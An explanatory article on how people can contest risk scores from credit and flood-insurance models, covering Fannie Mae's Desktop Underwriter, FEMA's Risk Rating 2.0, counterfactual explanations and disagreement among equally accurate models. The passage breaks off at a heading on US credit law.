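# How people can contest the risk scores that models assign to them

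## What a risk score is and what it means to contest one

A risk score is a number or class that a model assigns to a person or property to estimate how likely or how costly a bad outcome is, such as a missed mortgage payment or a flooded ground floor. The model bases the score on inputs, which are recorded facts such as income or the height of the first floor. Lenders use risk scores to decide who gets credit, insurers use them to set prices, and governments use them to mark land as hazardous. Contesting a score means arguing that the score, or a decision based on it, was wrong and should be reviewed or reversed.

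People who find a wrong debt in their file can often get it corrected, but those who think the model gives debt too much weight seldom have anywhere to complain. A mortgage application shows where this difference comes from.

### From a loan file to a decision

Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, runs an automated underwriting system called Desktop Underwriter (DU). Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) describes the process. A lender enters the application data, orders a credit report and submits the file. DU estimates the risk of delinquency and returns a recommendation. The lender then approves or declines the loan and must also confirm that the data were accurate.

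Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists inputs such as payment history, past foreclosures, the size of the down payment, savings left after closing, and the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debts divided by monthly income). It also gives the direction of each input's effect. A payment 30 days late hurts more if it happened in the last three months than if it happened several years ago. Large savings can offset other risks, and a high debt-to-income ratio hurts most when combined with other risks. Because the list doesn't include weights, applicants can learn from it that less debt would help, but not how much less they would need.

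Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a hypothetical first-time home buyer, Aisha, whose mortgage application a bank's automated system rejects because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose she earns $6,000 a month and her monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, total $2,100, a ratio of 35%. Her file still lists a $600 monthly payment on a car loan she has paid off, so the system computes 45%. From that ratio and her other inputs, the model estimates an 88% chance that she will repay. With the correct ratio, it would have estimated 93%. The bank refuses her because its threshold, the score at which the decision changes, is 90%.

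Applicants cannot always see the threshold. DU loans used to require a credit score of at least 620. (A credit score is itself a risk score, a three-digit number that a separate model computes from the files of Equifax, TransUnion and Experian.) Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the minimum for new files from 16 November 2025 and left eligibility to DU's analysis of the risk factors. This helps someone with a score of 610, which would previously have ruled them out by itself. But refused applicants can no longer check their score against a fixed minimum.

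### From a property score to a price

A property score often leads to a price instead of a yes or no. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the US National Flood Insurance Program and prices its policies building by building, using a method called Risk Rating 2.0. FEMA (2025) states the rule as "the higher the risk, the higher the flood insurance premium". The inputs include distance to water, elevation and the cost of rebuilding. FEMA also uses catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters to estimate the expected losses at a location. It determines the height of the first floor with its own tools, so owners no longer need a surveyor's certificate to buy a policy. This is convenient for owners, but their premium may depend on a height they never supplied.

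According to LSU AgCenter's *What is Risk Rating 2.0?*, a building on a crawlspace with its first floor 3 feet above the adjacent ground gets a 22.1% discount compared with the same building at 0 feet, and the discount varies continuously between whole feet. If the discount applies to $1,000 of premium, the owner pays $779. If FEMA mistakenly records the floor at 0 feet, the owner pays the full $1,000, about 28% too much.

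So an error has different effects depending on whether a score is compared with a cutoff or used to set a price. The car loan wrongly listed in Aisha's file mattered only because it moved her score below the 90% cutoff. If the model had put her at 97% with the right ratio and 92% with the wrong one, she would have had her mortgage and probably never heard about the mistake. A borrower who corrects a loan file may still be refused, because the corrected score may also fall below the cutoff. When a score sets a price, even an error of half a foot in a home's height costs or saves the owner something. Correcting the height should change the bill, though perhaps not by enough to be worth the paperwork.

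### Where the chain can fail

A wrong input is the most obvious failure and the easiest to document, but not every mistake in a file makes the score wrong. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-09, Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015) describes a public record that appears three times in a merged credit report, once from each bureau. Fannie Mae's underwriting software, DU, does not count the duplicates, so they don't change the risk analysis.

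The model can also be flawed when every input is correct. The population may have changed since developers trained the model, or they may have trained it to predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs.

A prediction can also be wrong about someone because the model does not use a relevant fact. Huang and Grote imagine a man, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model flags as likely to suffer chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and iron deficiency causes fatigue, so the pattern behind the prediction is sound. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The prediction is therefore probably wrong about him, even though the hospital has his diet right and its model is generally accurate.

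A threshold or a rule can be unfair even when the estimates are good. A lender that loses nine dollars on each default for every dollar it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a 90% chance of repayment, but that calculation counts only the lender's money. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the threshold as an ethical choice, because whoever sets it accepts a certain rate of mistaken refusals. Software can also compute every score correctly but apply a rule that nobody should use. Huang and Grote discuss the discrimination case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. The complaint was that employers' screening software relied on personality tests that had no bearing on low-skill service work and that shut out people with certain mental health conditions.

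Finally, the decision-maker can misuse a good score, for instance by treating a recommendation as an order. Huang and Grote point out that a person with discretion may also make up for a bad model, but they then set this possibility aside and assume full automation. This limits their account, because a lender always makes the final decision on a DU loan.

Fannie Mae's instructions for responding to "Refer with Caution", DU's unfavourable recommendation, give some idea of which failures people look for. Under *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), a lender who receives one should check the recorded income, assets and debts, look for relevant information outside the submission, correct the file and resubmit it, and consider whether extenuating circumstances caused any serious credit trouble. If the result does not change, the lender may underwrite the loan by hand where the loan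 product allows it. This is a decent routine for wrong inputs and missing facts, but it does not address a poor model, because underwriting by hand bypasses DU without changing it for the next applicant. Fannie Mae wrote the routine for lenders, and no step in it depends on a request from the borrower.

### What will happen and what the inputs warrant

Suppose 85 of 100 applicants with identical inputs would repay a loan. The model estimates an 85% chance of repayment for each applicant, but the lender requires 90%, so it refuses all 100, including the 85 who would have repaid. The model still scored every applicant correctly, because 85% is what their inputs warrant.

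Freiesleben and colleagues make this precise. Write $y = 1$ for a person who would repay and $y = 0$ for one who would not. Let $x$ be the person's true inputs and $\tilde{x}$ the inputs on file. Let $p(x)$ be the real share of people with inputs $x$ who repay, $\hat{p}$ the model's estimate of that share, and $\tau$ the threshold. There are then three decisions to compare:

- a lender who could see the future would approve exactly when $y = 1$;
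- a lender with true inputs and true probabilities would approve when $p(x) > \tau$;
- an actual lender approves when $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal "normatively incorrect" if the applicant would have repaid ($y = 1$). The norm here is only the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay. A refusal is "epistemically incorrect" in their terms if the applicant's true inputs warranted a loan, meaning that the probability of repayment given those inputs was above the lender's threshold ($p(x) > \tau$). An epistemically incorrect refusal must come from an error in the file ($\tilde{x}$ differs from $x$) or in the model ($\hat{p}$ differs from $p$).

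A decision can use correct inputs and still be wrong about the outcome, as it was for the 85 good borrowers who were refused. It can also be right about the outcome despite an incorrect input. If Aisha had lost her job a year later and defaulted, her refusal would have matched what happened, but it would still have been based on a debt she did not owe.

Freiesleben and colleagues rank a misjudged outcome as the stronger ground for reversal. But nobody can observe the outcome at the time, and a refused borrower never gets the loan that would show whether the refusal was wrong. In their extreme case, all the evidence is against an applicant who later wins the lottery. Even a careful review at the time could not have saved that application. Property scores have a similar problem. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 74% chance of staying dry for 30 years, so 30 years without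 a flood is some evidence against a high score, but weaker evidence than most owners feel it to be.

In practice, people who contest a score argue about what the evidence warrants. They can say that the file is wrong or that the model uses it incorrectly, or they can add a fact. Adding a fact moves a person from the group of 100 into a smaller group, which may have a much better repayment record.

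### Contesting, recourse and justification

The house with its first floor at 0 feet on file also shows the difference between contesting a decision and recourse, which means accepting the decision and changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. If the floor is really 3 feet up, the old bill was wrong and the owner can contest it. If the floor really is at 0 feet, the bill was right, but the owner can raise the house to pay less in future.

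Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count review, correction and a rerun of the procedure as forms of revocation. They add that contesting is adversarial, unlike recourse, which is cooperative, because an institution may prefer that nobody finds its errors. Advice meant for recourse can do harm when the decision was mistaken. If a bank scored Aisha from an incorrect record, for example, advising her to pay down her debts would have her spend her savings to make up for the bank's error.

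To justify using a model on everyone, its developers and the institution must show that it is reliable and fair, and that the institution should be using it at all. Experts test the model, and the evidence is its overall track record. When someone contests a score, the burden of proof falls on that person. If a model is right 95% of the time, its owner may be justified in using it, and Yaojun must argue that he belongs to the other 5%. Even if using the model is unjustified, that does not settle every individual case, because a model can harm a group as a whole without harming each member.

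A challenge to the model itself falls between the two. An applicant who says that DU gives too little credit for savings is complaining about their own refusal. But if they are right, the same fault affects every other applicant, and the proof is in thousands of loan files that they cannot see. Challenging an input takes one document about one person, which largely explains why people often get facts corrected but rarely get a model changed.

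Alfrink and colleagues (2023) define contestability much more broadly. In their framework, which Huang and Grote contrast with their own, contestability protects people from fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by keeping human intervention possible throughout the relationship between those who run a system and those subject to it. It covers the system's whole design, including whom the developers consult before building it, what safeguards they add, who monitors it and which outsiders may inspect it. This breadth is appealing because a bad model or an unfair threshold is best caught before it harms anyone. Huang and Grote keep to the narrow notion because, they argue, defending a model for a whole population takes different information from what one refused person needs. The narrow notion is also easier to check, since it requires only finding out whether the person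 received something they could use to demand a review.

### Why contesting matters

The practical reason to let people contest their scores is to correct errors. People know things about their own debts and houses that no file contains, and asking them is easy. But this mostly corrects scores that are too harsh, since borrowers whom a lender approved by mistake do not complain.

Huang and Grote put more weight on agency. Their opponents would rather have independent bodies establish that a model is safe, roughly as they do for medicines, or would study its effects on society as a whole. Huang and Grote reply that these safeguards give the scored person no role. Legitimacy is another reason to allow challenges. Institutions that exercise power over people owe them decisions justified on terms they can accept, and a decision that nobody can question is hard to defend on those terms. Freiesleben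 and colleagues go further and doubt whether an institution that cannot support challenges should automate the decision at all.

They are more hopeful than Huang and Grote about how a challenge will go. They think the two sides want the same thing, because a bank that wants to lend to people who repay should be glad to learn that it has refused one. They concede that many real settings are not like this. The hope seems reasonable for loans but weaker for insurance premiums, because an insurer that accepts a homeowner's correction simply collects less money. Critics of the whole idea also object to the cost, the exposure of trade secrets, and a double standard, since human loan officers do not have to explain themselves this thoroughly. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

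### Enough for a review, enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote separate two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, and someone must then review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to change the decision. What counts as enough depends on the law and on the practice of the field.

A letter from the car lender would get Aisha a review, but she would get the mortgage only if the bank reran the model with a ratio of 35% and the estimate cleared 90%. If the estimate came out at 89%, the refusal would stand even though her complaint was correct. Only the bank can rerun the model, so if it required people to prove, before it opened a review, that the decision would change, it would shut out nearly everyone with a good case.

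Fannie Mae's procedure for credit report errors has two separate steps. The lender first obtains written evidence of the error, such as a supplement to the credit report or a document from the creditor that made the mistake. The lender then resubmits the corrected file to Desktop Underwriter (DU) for a new recommendation, which may not be better.

Huang and Grote base their definition on the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues require the stricter one, evidence that should lead the decision maker to reverse the decision by its own criteria. They name three candidates: an input whose correction would reverse the result, a neglected fact that would reverse it if considered, and disagreement about the person among models that are equally good overall.

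## Which evidence can overturn a score

Computer scientists have built many tools that explain why a model gave someone a particular score, and they often present these tools as a way to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues think the tools mostly don't help with this. In their view, the tools can show that a model makes a mistake about someone similar to the applicant, but that is not a good enough reason to reverse the applicant's own refusal.

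They count a possible applicant as "similar" if that applicant's inputs lie within some small distance $\epsilon$ of the real applicant's inputs. The decision is "somewhere contestable" if the lender would decide wrongly about at least one similar applicant. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if it gets at least one similar applicant's probability wrong, whether or not that changes a decision. Both conditions are easy to meet. Nearly every model is wrong about somebody, so an applicant who proves it has told the bank little about their own case.

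### Explanations and common sense

Freiesleben and colleagues examine three kinds of explanation:

- A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "with $5,000 more income you would have got the loan".
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) runs many slightly altered versions of the applicant's file through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Each input gets a weight, and the sign of the weight shows whether the input pushes the score up or down for people like the applicant.
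- An Anchor is a set of conditions, such as a long loan and a low checking balance, under which the model nearly always reaches the same decision whatever the other inputs are.

Explanations of a score, by themselves, only describe the model. To find a mistake, a loan applicant also needs some idea of what a good model would do, and most people get that from common sense. For example, two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision, and a higher income shouldn't hurt an applicant's chances. Some facts, such as very large savings, may be reason enough to approve a loan.

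A decision tree trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers shows how an explanation can clash with common sense. The tree refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but it would have approved the same person for 1,382. The explanation method LIME likewise gave the requested amount a positive weight. However, the tree was a bad model. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly, and since 70% of the borrowers were good risks, approving everybody would have done slightly better.

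If two versions of a loan application deserve the same decision but receive different ones, one of those decisions is wrong. The wrong one could be the approval, so the difference doesn't show that the applicant deserved the loan.

One of the paper's counterexamples shows this with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is $p(x) = x$ and the threshold is 0.5. The model computes $\hat{p}(x) = 2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $\hat{p}(x) = 2 - 2x$ otherwise, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while a neighbour at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. (The paper puts the neighbour at exactly 0.25, but the estimate there only equals the threshold, so the model still refuses.) The applicant can rightly complain that the bank treated two similar people differently. But their real chances of repaying are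 20% and 26%, so the error the applicant has found is the neighbour's approval, and the bank should have refused both.

LIME also fails on the same model. Around $x = 0.6$, LIME's explanation is that a higher $x$ lowers the score, although a higher $x$ actually raises the chance of repayment. The model is badly wrong there, yet it correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that point.

The argument is weaker for Anchors. Suppose anyone with savings above a certain level deserves a loan, and the applicant has such savings. Then the refusal itself was wrong, not just a neighbour's decision. But the applicant could show this with only the rule and the refusal letter. An Anchor adds something only when the rule covers the neighbours but not the applicant, and then it again proves only an error in the neighbours' decisions.

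The common-sense rules assumed so far are often wrong. An applicant aged 17 may closely resemble one aged 18, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign for the loan. A very high income may come from erratic self-employment, so it doesn't always mean lower risk.

An error in a similar case can still be worth reporting. An applicant who can show that the bank would have approved a larger loan but not a smaller one seems to meet Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review.

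### What counterfactuals reveal and what they miss

Counterfactuals are most useful when a model uses a trait that it shouldn't. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have selected if he had had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the missing year, but the counterfactual about race gives Kenji grounds to demand a review, and Huang and Grote argue that he should be free to use it. Someone who wants recourse needs to know what they can change, so one explanation rarely serves for both contesting a decision and seeking recourse.

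Ruling out discrimination requires testing many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Each combination of traits therefore needs its own check, which means three checks for two traits and 31 for five. These checks can also miss discrimination that works through a stand-in for a trait. In a segregated city, a postcode carries much of the same information as race, so changing only the recorded race would not reveal discrimination based on the postcode.

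Sometimes a person needs more than a true counterfactual to overturn a score. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, would also have had to show that his disorder caused his low personality score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another candidate with the same counterfactual might have had no such evidence.

Data errors are harder to find through counterfactual explanations. Aisha's file lists a car loan that she has paid off. If the bank told her that it would have approved a debt-to-income ratio below 41%, she would spot the problem, because she can work out that hers is 35%. If the bank told her instead that another $10,000 in savings would have been enough, that might be just as true, but she would learn nothing about the car loan. Errors can appear anywhere in a file, so no one can design a rule that selects the counterfactuals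 that would reveal them. Huang and Grote propose showing her the file.

Counterfactuals are only slightly more useful when a generally sound pattern fails for one person. Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, can use the statement "if you were not vegan, the model would not have flagged you", but only because he knows how diet, iron, fatigue and his own illness are related. He was also lucky to get that counterfactual instead of one about his sleep, for example.

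The institution usually chooses which counterfactual a person gets, meaning which change it says would have led to a different score. It can pick counterfactuals that are true but harmless to itself, a practice that the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but a reason such as "too much debt" may not tell an applicant which debts the lender counted.

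Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm could change his personality score and see whether his risk score changes, then do the same with his race. The institution would no longer choose which explanation he gets. The number of questions is limited because someone with enough answers can reconstruct the model or work out private facts about other people. People would therefore have to choose their questions carefully, either starting with their strongest suspicion or spreading their questions over finances, behaviour and personal traits. Many will not know which factors to ask about, so Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who know the model and have seen earlier disputes. This would probably help more than the queries alone, but it would cost far more.

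### Wrong inputs

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model, mainly to check whether a corrected input would change the decision. Their argument for treating a wrong input as grounds for reversal assumes that the bank's model is right. If the applicant proves that the true inputs are $x$ rather than the recorded $\tilde{x}$, and the model decides differently for $x$, then the applicant's circumstances did not warrant the recorded decision. The bank can hardly object to the assumption, since it relies on the same model for everyone else. This gives the applicant a large advantage, because they can win without criticising the model.

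Some inputs have no single correct value. A salesperson on commission may earn $3,000 one month and $9,000 the next, so the dispute is about which months to average.

With a query, Aisha could check whether the corrected ratio would get her the mortgage before she spends weeks getting a letter from the car lender. If it wouldn't, she could look for a second mistake in the file or decide not to get the letter.

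### When equally good models disagree

If the file is correct, the applicant has to find fault with the model. One way to do that without seeing inside the model is to show that other models score the same file differently.

A developer who trains a credit model makes some choices from knowledge of lending, some from habit, and some arbitrarily, such as the random number that starts the training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but reach different decisions about some applicants. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity, and they call the collection of similarly accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

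Let $d$ be the decision that the applicant's inputs warrant and $\hat{d}$ the decision of a model drawn at random from those the developer could just as well have trained. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

$$P(\hat{d} \neq d) \geq \min\{P(\hat{d} = 1),\ P(\hat{d} = 0)\}.$$

To estimate the right-hand side, the lender trains several such models and takes the smaller of the share that approve the applicant and the share that refuse. Suppose the lender trains 20 models and 7 of them approve an applicant whom it refused. The estimate is $\min(7/20,\ 13/20) = 0.35$. At least 35% of the models must be wrong about this applicant, because 13 of the 20 are wrong if the applicant deserves approval and 7 are wrong if the applicant deserves refusal.

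The 35% bound applies to the error rate of a randomly drawn model, not to the chance that the refusal was wrong. Suppose that four out of five applicants with this 13–7 split deserve refusal. Then an applicant whom the bank refused has only a 20% chance of having been refused wrongly, while a randomly drawn model is wrong 41% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.65$), which is consistent with the bound. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) likewise treats multiplicity as a question of whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct.

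The bound is also symmetrical, so it is 0.35 whether 7 or 13 of the 20 models approve an applicant. An applicant with 13 approvals has a much better complaint, because one with 7 would still lose if the lender let all 20 models vote. To be informative, a lender should therefore report how many models approved.

Agreement among 20 models doesn't prove that a score is right, because models trained on the same skewed records can all be wrong. Small samples of models also understate disagreement. If the possible models split evenly, the share in the minority would average about 0.41 in sets of 20, instead of 0.50.

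The reason the models disagree also matters. They may all put the applicant close to the threshold, at 79% or 81% when the threshold is 80%. Somebody has to fall just on the wrong side of any threshold, so the complaint is fairly weak. Or some models may estimate 40% and others 95%, which suggests that the lender knows very little about people like this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues count both situations as promising for a challenge, but the wide spread looks like a much better reason to bring in a human reviewer.

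When models that are about equally accurate disagree about a loan applicant, the applicant can argue for reversal on the grounds that the bank has no reason to prefer its own model's answer. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) repeats earlier researchers' description of this problem as a "crisis of justifiability". The argument is a good reason to open a review, but it supports reversal only if most of the models would have approved the applicant, or if the bank has agreed to resolve doubtful cases in the applicant's favour.

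### How much credit models disagree

People whose scores fall near the decision threshold have the most reason to worry. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) trained up to 20 models, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, on each of nine public credit datasets of 1,000 to 251,503 records. He kept those within 5% of the best one on AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky cases above safe ones, and counted how often they disagreed with the best model. They almost never disagreed when the models were on average more than 90% confident, but near the threshold the rate of disagreement rose to between 50% and 80%.

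On average, 6.2% of the models disagreed with the best one about people with the more common outcome, and 13.8% disagreed with it about people with the rarer outcome, which in credit data is usually default. Disagreement was therefore higher among people who mostly did turn out to be bad risks, so lenders should be careful about treating it as a sign that a refusal was wrong.

Two features of the study probably inflate its figures. First, its 5% tolerance is generous. On the largest dataset the best model had an AUC of 0.856, so a model with 0.814 would still qualify, though a lender could fairly call it worse. Second, the models used different scales. When Cavus adjusted their outputs so that the estimated probabilities better matched observed frequencies, the best of three methods for each group cut the averages to 1.8% and 8.4%. However, the adjustment increased disagreement on the two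 smallest well-calibrated datasets.

In an earlier paper, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) found larger effects in models that predict violent reoffending. Models within 1% of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. These shares are much higher than Cavus's partly because one differing prediction counts as a conflict, whereas Cavus averaged over all the models. In another example, they tried to break the tie with a second criterion, but 102 models were still within 1% of the best on that criterion too.

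Since April 2026, lenders selling mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been able to use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 credit scores. According to National Mortgage Professional's *'Great Credit Score War' Heats Up*, the American Enterprise Institute found little difference in how well the two predict default. Certified Credit's *FICO vs VantageScore 4.0* (2026) puts the gap between a single borrower's two scores at 10 to 30 points. That figure is a vendor's claim, not a study's finding, but if it is roughly right, some borrowers will pay more because of which score their lender picked.

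### How much property models disagree

When a score sets a price, the spread of the models' estimates matters more than how many fall on each side of a cutoff. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extended the measures of multiplicity from yes-or-no decisions to risk estimates for this kind of purpose.

*Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026) is the largest comparison of property models, covering about 83 million single-family homes in the United States. It compares the average yearly loss that two modelling firms, CoreLogic and First Street, estimate for each home. The table restates the two firms' averages per $100,000 of rebuilding cost.

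| Hazard | CoreLogic average | First Street average | Average gap for the same home | Correlation across homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | $55 | $58 | $90 | 0.20 |
| Hurricane wind | $38 | $44 | $32 | 0.71 |
| Wildfire | $7 | $9 | $11 | 0.31 |

The firms give nearly the same estimate of flood damage for the average home, but they disagree about which homes will be damaged. For the three hazards together, their estimates for the same home differ by an average of $322 a year, which is about as large as the average estimate. For one home in a hundred, the gap is roughly $5,600 or more. Averaging over whole counties raises the correlation between the firms' estimates only to 0.53 for flood and 0.54 for wildfire.

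The disagreement affects what homeowners pay for insurance. In a sample of about 9.5 million homeowners' policies, which cover wind and wildfire but not flood, premiums were almost ten times as sensitive to CoreLogic's risk estimates as to First Street's. If CoreLogic rates a house as high-risk and First Street rates it as low-risk, the owner's premium will probably reflect CoreLogic's estimate.

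This still isn't predictive multiplicity in the strict sense. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues assume that the two firms' estimates are equally informative, and explicitly decline to say which is better. The firms also use different data about storms and buildings. An insurer can tell an unhappy owner that its own model is the better one, and nothing in the study refutes that.

Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024), in *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, compared First Street's flood data with their own model across 1.77 million parcels of land in Los Angeles. The two agreed on only about a quarter of the area at risk. The researchers consider their model better because it includes the city's street drains. If they are right, an owner there has a specific reason to distrust the national model, which helps more than showing only that two models disagree.

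Some scores disagree because the models measure different things or get a property's location wrong. CarbonPlan, a climate nonprofit, compared scores from the firms XDI and Jupiter and found "only minimal consistency" among the locations with higher risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Clashing Risk Predictions Cast Doubt on Black Box Climate Models* (2024). But XDI scores the share of a property's value at risk, while Jupiter scores the hazard, such as the depth of a rare flood, so their scores would differ even if both firms predicted the same flooding. Carrier Management (2025) describes a British industry exercise in which 13 firms rated the same 100 properties, with wildly different results. The organisers deliberately gave incomplete locations for 20 of them, and one model placed a well-known Boston store on a similarly named road in Atlanta. An owner with two conflicting scores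 should check that both models used the right address before concluding that either is flawed.

A model that predicts total losses accurately can also be wrong about which homes are risky. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) compares the three models behind federal flood insurance prices with claims since 1978. On average, the models predict $1.80 of loss a year per $1,000 of coverage, and the actual figure was $1.74. Since 2000 it has been $2.37, so the close match depends on the period. First Street's estimates were about twice as high as those of the federal program's models, and another firm's estimates for Florida were about 13 times lower than the others. A homeowner could cite these results against a model whose totals are far off, but they wouldn't help against a model that gets the total right and overestimates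 the risk to that homeowner's house.

### Facts that the model leaves out

Freiesleben and colleagues call a relevant fact that the model leaves out "overruling evidence" if the model's inputs and that fact together warrant a different decision than the inputs alone. An applicant can present such evidence without disputing the model or the accuracy of its inputs.

How strong the new fact must be depends on how far the applicant's score is below the threshold. Suppose a model correctly gives an applicant an 85% chance of repaying, and the threshold is 90%. The odds of repayment are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, and the applicant needs better than 9 to 1. So the fact must be at least 1.6 times as common among similar borrowers who repay as among those who default. Several years of rent paid on time might well be strong enough. An applicant who starts at 60% would need a fact at least six times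 as common among those who repay, which few documents can provide.

This ground for reversal rests on an old philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that if the lender's probabilities are correct both with and without $E$, using $E$ never increases the expected number of decisions that misjudge the outcome. They state the theorem for any threshold, but in one step of the proof they assume that comparing the true probability with the threshold produces the fewest possible mistakes, which is guaranteed only when the threshold is 0.5. A lender who wanted the fewest mistakes would approve anyone more likely than not to repay, while one who requires an 80% chance of repayment has chosen to turn away many good borrowers to avoid a few bad ones.

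The theorem fails in a small example. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 0.8, and everyone has a 0.85 chance. The lender approves them all, and 15% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then divides the applicants into two equal groups, one with a 0.95 chance and one with a 0.75 chance. The lender approves the stronger group and is wrong about 5% of its members. It refuses the weaker group and is wrong about 75% of them, since that many would have repaid. Overall, the new evidence raises the share of wrong decisions from 15% to 40%.

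The lender's threshold of 0.8 still makes sense if a bad loan costs four times as much as a wrongful refusal. Counting a wrongful refusal as 1, the average loss per applicant was $0.15 \times 4 = 0.60$ before the new evidence and $0.5 \times (0.05 \times 4) + 0.5 \times (0.75 \times 1) = 0.475$ afterwards. The evidence led to more mistakes but reduced the average loss. The paper also cites an older result that free evidence never lowers expected utility. That result still holds as long as the threshold matches the costs of the two kinds of mistake.

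The flaw hardly matters for people who appeal, because they want a refusal turned into an approval, and all the extra mistakes in the example came from evidence that turned approvals into refusals. If a new fact lifts an applicant's true chance of repaying above a threshold of 0.5 or more, approval is more likely to be right than refusal. A bank that hears evidence from people it has refused will therefore make fewer mistakes on average. If it collects extra evidence about everybody, it may refuse more good borrowers, even as its losses fall.

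In practice, nobody has the probabilities. The hospital in Yaojun's case probably has no model of how thalassemia changes the risk of fatigue in vegans, so it can't rerun the prediction the way a bank can after correcting a debt. Yaojun has to explain why his illness matters, and someone has to judge the explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this often turns into a negotiation. They think institutions should be most willing to listen when the model is not very accurate, or when its prediction for that person is uncertain.

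### Cost, gaming and secrecy

The comparison may not need as many as 20 models, which could be expensive to train, especially if each has to meet the same fairness standards as the model in use. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a small set of models can closely match the disagreement measured across about two million decision trees, if the models in the set vary in both training data and settings. A lender could also save money by running the comparison only for people near the threshold, where Cavus found nearly all the disagreement. Haghighat and colleagues instead reduce the disagreement in advance, trading some accuracy for more consistent answers. None of these methods lowers the cost of human reviewers, who are needed most for evidence that could overrule a score.

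One worry is that people who learn how a model works will game it by adjusting their files to get better scores. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off will be best at this, so openness could widen inequality. Gaming is less of a concern when people correct errors, because they need evidence, as Aisha does to prove that she paid off the car loan. It is more of a concern with queries. Someone who learns that savings matter a great deal might borrow money from a relative for a week, apply, and give it back. The German applicant would simply ask to borrow 1,382. But in that case the bank's main problem is a model that gives people better scores for borrowing more, and the bank would benefit from finding that out. A sensible rule might allow queries only about a decision already made, and require proof of any changed input before it counts.

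Applicants contesting a score can send only the evidence that helps them, such as the one good bank statement out of twelve. A reviewer can check for this by asking for all twelve statements.

Companies object most strongly to giving away their models. Trade secret protection varies by jurisdiction, but an applicant needs only the inputs on file, the answers to a few queries, and the number of comparable models that would have approved the application. None of these includes the model's code or weights. Secrecy is an especially poor reason to withhold the inputs, because they are the applicant's own data.

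Counting how many models agree with a score requires trust in whoever picks the models. Cavus warns that a developer can choose among defensible settings to steer one person's result and still pass an audit of overall accuracy. Similarly, a lender could pick 20 comparison models that all agree with its score. Freiesleben and colleagues would draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's inputs. That is the right rule, but an applicant cannot check that the lender followed it, so someone independent would have to.

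Homeowners are worse off, since they can't train a rival flood model and the firms seldom let anyone compare theirs. When CarbonPlan asked for data, First Street, Verisk, ZestyAI and several others declined or didn't respond, Insurance Journal reported. More openness is possible, as in Florida, where a state commission reviews the flood models that insurers may use for pricing and has published three of the submissions. Dusseau and colleagues used them to find the firm whose estimates would have to be 13 times as high to match the rest.

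## Disputing credit files and credit refusals in the United States

Two federal laws give people in the United States most of their rights over credit decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) lets them see and correct the files that reporting agencies such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion keep on them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and federal rules called Regulation B cover the details. Aisha, the hypothetical home buyer whose file still lists a car loan she has paid off, would need both laws. She could learn from the lender's reasons that debt was the problem, then check her file to find which debt was listed wrongly.

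### What a refused borrower learns

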